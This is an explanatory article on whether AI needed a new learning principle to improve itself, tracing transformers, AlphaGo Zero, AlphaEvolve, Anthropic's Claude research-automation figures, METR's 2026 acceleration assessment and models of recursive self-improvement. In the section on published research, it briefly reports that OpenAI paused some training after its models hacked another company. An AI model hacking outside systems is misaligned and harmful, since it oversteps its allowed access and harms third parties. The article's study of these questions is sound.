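The transformer is the best candidate for a missing principle. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists it among a few recent "eureka" moments in AI. OpenAI's work on scaling laws also found that LSTMs predicted the first words of a passage about as well as transformers but soon stopped benefiting from further context, while transformers kept improving over hundreds of words. LSTMs might therefore have hit a limit that no affordable amount of computation could overcome.

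But LeCun had said that a principle of learning was missing, and the transformer still learned by predicting the next word. Its central operation, attention, was already in use by 2014. Pretraining had also brought large gains with an LSTM, and in the first GPT it mattered more than the transformer did. More recently, researchers have built networks that carry a summary from word to word, like an LSTM, but can process a text in parallel during training. The best known is Mamba, from 2023, which matched transformers of similar size at up to about 3 billion weights. The transformer was probably one good solution among others to the engineering problem of training on huge amounts of text without losing track of distant words.

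LeCun's own example of common sense shows how far this went. His 2017 slides include the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", in which "it" means the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. LeCun thought machines would have to learn how the world works by observing it before they could understand such sentences. In 2020 GPT-3 got about 88% of a standard set of them right without being shown any examples first, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the sentences had appeared in its training text, but it did only slightly worse on the others.

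The claim holds up better for images, where larger networks alone had not closed the gap and researchers needed new training objectives. But researchers took about five years to develop these objectives, and most adapted earlier methods.

LeCun may still be right about video. He understood early that video is hard to predict because the future is uncertain, but he saw the solution much less clearly. In 2017 he called adversarial networks the key to prediction under uncertainty, though he added that a complete solution was far away. Most leading video generators now use diffusion instead, and LeCun himself has moved on to JEPA.

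### Learning from checks instead of labels

The argument also depends on unlabelled data being the only route to self-improvement. But in AI research, as in mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result. Nobody has to label a change as an improvement if a program runs faster and still passes its tests, or if a network makes fewer errors on new images.

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained a network to design other networks. They trained each design it proposed on labelled CIFAR-10 photographs and used the resulting accuracy as the reward. After trying 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics processors in parallel, the program found one with an error rate of 3.65%, slightly better than a comparable network designed by people. It had improved a part of AI research without any unsupervised pretraining. But it could only combine building blocks that Zoph and Le had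 chosen, and it could not invent a new training method or detect a poor benchmark.

LeCun's question about human games got an answer in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor. It started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaGo Zero needed neither human games nor unsupervised learning because the rules of Go determine who has won. Few other problems can be simulated as exactly or with as little computation.

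Today's systems combine the two routes. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the models build on the best ones. The company reported that AlphaEvolve had made one part of the code used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Language models were therefore helping to train their successors, but a 1% saving is far from an intelligence explosion.

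Anthropic measures similar work by giving each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 reached a speed-up of about 3 times, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. It warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so these figures do not mean that real training became 52 times faster.

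The company also let a group of Claude agents work on an open research problem, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each solution as

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97%, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed all the experiments themselves. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

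These examples make it hard to argue that only learning from unlabelled data could lead to self-improvement. They don't show that such learning was unnecessary, because every Claude model first learned from enormous amounts of text. The belief that self-improving systems would need unsupervised learning was therefore roughly right in practice, but its holders were wrong to assume that this learning had to resemble how animals learn by watching the world. Once models had gained a broad knowledge of programming and research from text, much of their further improvement could come from automatic checks.

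### How much AI contributes to AI research in 2026

The most recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

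METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it said the figure was very uncertain. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI added about 0.7 and other changes about 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the explanation.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two more reasons for caution: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

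Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying the details could help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

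METR did not find a system that improves itself without people. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself. METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year, but Infobae reports that it was not confident about this and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

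The result surprised some people who follow the field closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Shortly before, Anthropic had published its own estimates, which were at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz, and 1.7 times for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

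Anthropic's September 2026 measure shows how its AI research and development is divided between people and AI. It uses a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By the company's own assessment, based on internal messages and documents, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, which includes work that AI does under close human direction, and none was at AL5.

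These are shares of work, and they don't directly show how much faster the research goes. Suppose AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor of s. The whole then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes 90% of the work 4 times as fast, the whole becomes about 3.1 times as fast. Even if that 90% took no time at all, the remaining 10% would limit the speed-up to 10 times. Open Philanthropy's notes made a similar point in 2015, when they described strongly non-linear returns from moving from 90% automation to 100%. Anthropic said in June that human review of code had already become a bottleneck.

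Reports by the people doing the work are even harder to interpret. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the typical respondent claimed to produce about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, informal polls gave an average of about 12 times for the newest internal model. METR regarded those polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but the trial shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

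Anthropic's other figures have similar problems. The company reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, and that its engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. It said the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect automation in real companies either, and proposes tracking other quantities, such as the share of a company's research spending that goes to computers and other capital.

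Evidence from published research is more modest. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a peer-reviewed workshop accepted the first fully AI-generated paper in 2025, but experiments have so far confirmed few AI discoveries. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express reports. In its September 2026 update on this work, the company disclosed that it had paused some training after its models hacked another company, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Progress can therefore also depend on whether companies decide to slow down.

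### Faster research and self-sustaining research

Improvements in AI usually get harder to find, so AI can produce an intelligence explosion only if it speeds up research enough to make up for this. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed the question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR about a paper that models such feedback.

In a simple model, each doubling of AI capability makes research u times as fast, but the next doubling takes h times as much work as the last. Each doubling then takes h/u times as long as the one before.

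If the first doubling takes 12 months, with h = 1.5 and u = 1.3, the second takes about 14 months and the third about 16, so progress slows down even though AI is helping with the research. If u is 2 instead, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, just under 7 months and so on. In theory, any number of them would fit into four years, but a shortage of chips or electricity would stop this long before then.

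METR's results don't show that AI could keep speeding up its own development if the supply of computing power stopped growing. Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, which may look like the second case, but the company's computing power was also growing, though no faster than in earlier years. The acceleration also covers only about a year.

### When "no known method" means "a long time"

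The reasoning from 2015 needed an estimate of how long it takes to find a missing principle. One crude way to get an estimate is to look at how much work has already gone into the problem. If we have no idea whether researchers have done 1% or 99% of the necessary work, we might treat every share as equally likely. The chance that they will solve the problem by the time their total effort grows from E to E′ is then

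1 − E/E′

By 2015, researchers had worked on Boltzmann machines and their successors for about 30 years. If effort had been constant and stayed that way, the chance of a solution in the next five years would have been 1 − 30/35, or about 14%. If effort had instead long been doubling every two years and kept doubling, total effort would have grown by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7, in those five years. The chance would then have been 1 − 1/5.7, or about 82%.

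The exact numbers mean little, because nobody measured the effort and much of it went into supervised learning, but the difference between them still matters. NIPS attendance roughly doubled between 2015 and 2017, and the number of years a problem has been open is a poor guide to a field growing this fast. Work on other problems can also help, as it did when researchers who wanted better translation invented the transformer.

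It also matters whether a method improves with scale. In 2015 and early 2016, language models still produced nonsense, but larger ones trained on more text were clearly making better predictions. In unsupervised learning from photographs, better networks barely narrowed the gap with supervised pretraining. Both kinds of unsupervised learning looked weak if judged only by the quality of their results, but the way those results changed with scale suggested that text was more promising, although predicting GPT-3 would still have been bold.

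The lack of a method is stronger evidence that one is far off when many capable people have tried for years, more computing power hardly helps, and nobody can get the same result another way. Learning physics from video meets these conditions better than learning from text did, although video learning has also improved. Unsupervised learning as a whole met them poorly, partly because it was neglected, according to Open Philanthropy's contacts.

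People still make arguments of the same form. In its June 2026 article, Anthropic considers the possibility that more data and computing power cannot produce the judgement of a great researcher, in which case progress would need a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. The company thinks this is unlikely, and says most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude can increasingly do. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, but it also tested Claude's judgement.

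The researchers took 129 moments at which an employee had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. In 127 other cases where the employee had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Claude is therefore getting better at avoiding mistakes, but it seldom improves on a good decision. The first result suggests that current methods are still improving Claude's research judgement, but the second leaves it unclear how much they can improve it.

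Other people think the missing piece is data efficiency or continual learning. Children need far less language than models do. Employees keep learning on the job, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed once people start using it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the argument about continual learning in June 2025. He compared using such a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one attempt and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

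AI may be able to do AI research despite these weaknesses. Developers can train a new model every few months, and agents can keep notes and generate large amounts of data by running small experiments. These methods work less well for decisions about the largest training runs, which are so expensive that there are few examples to learn from. Human researchers could keep an important advantage there even if AI did nearly everything else. Patel himself guessed that by 2032 AI would learn office work on the job as easily as a person does, and he did not think the missing ability meant a wait of many decades.
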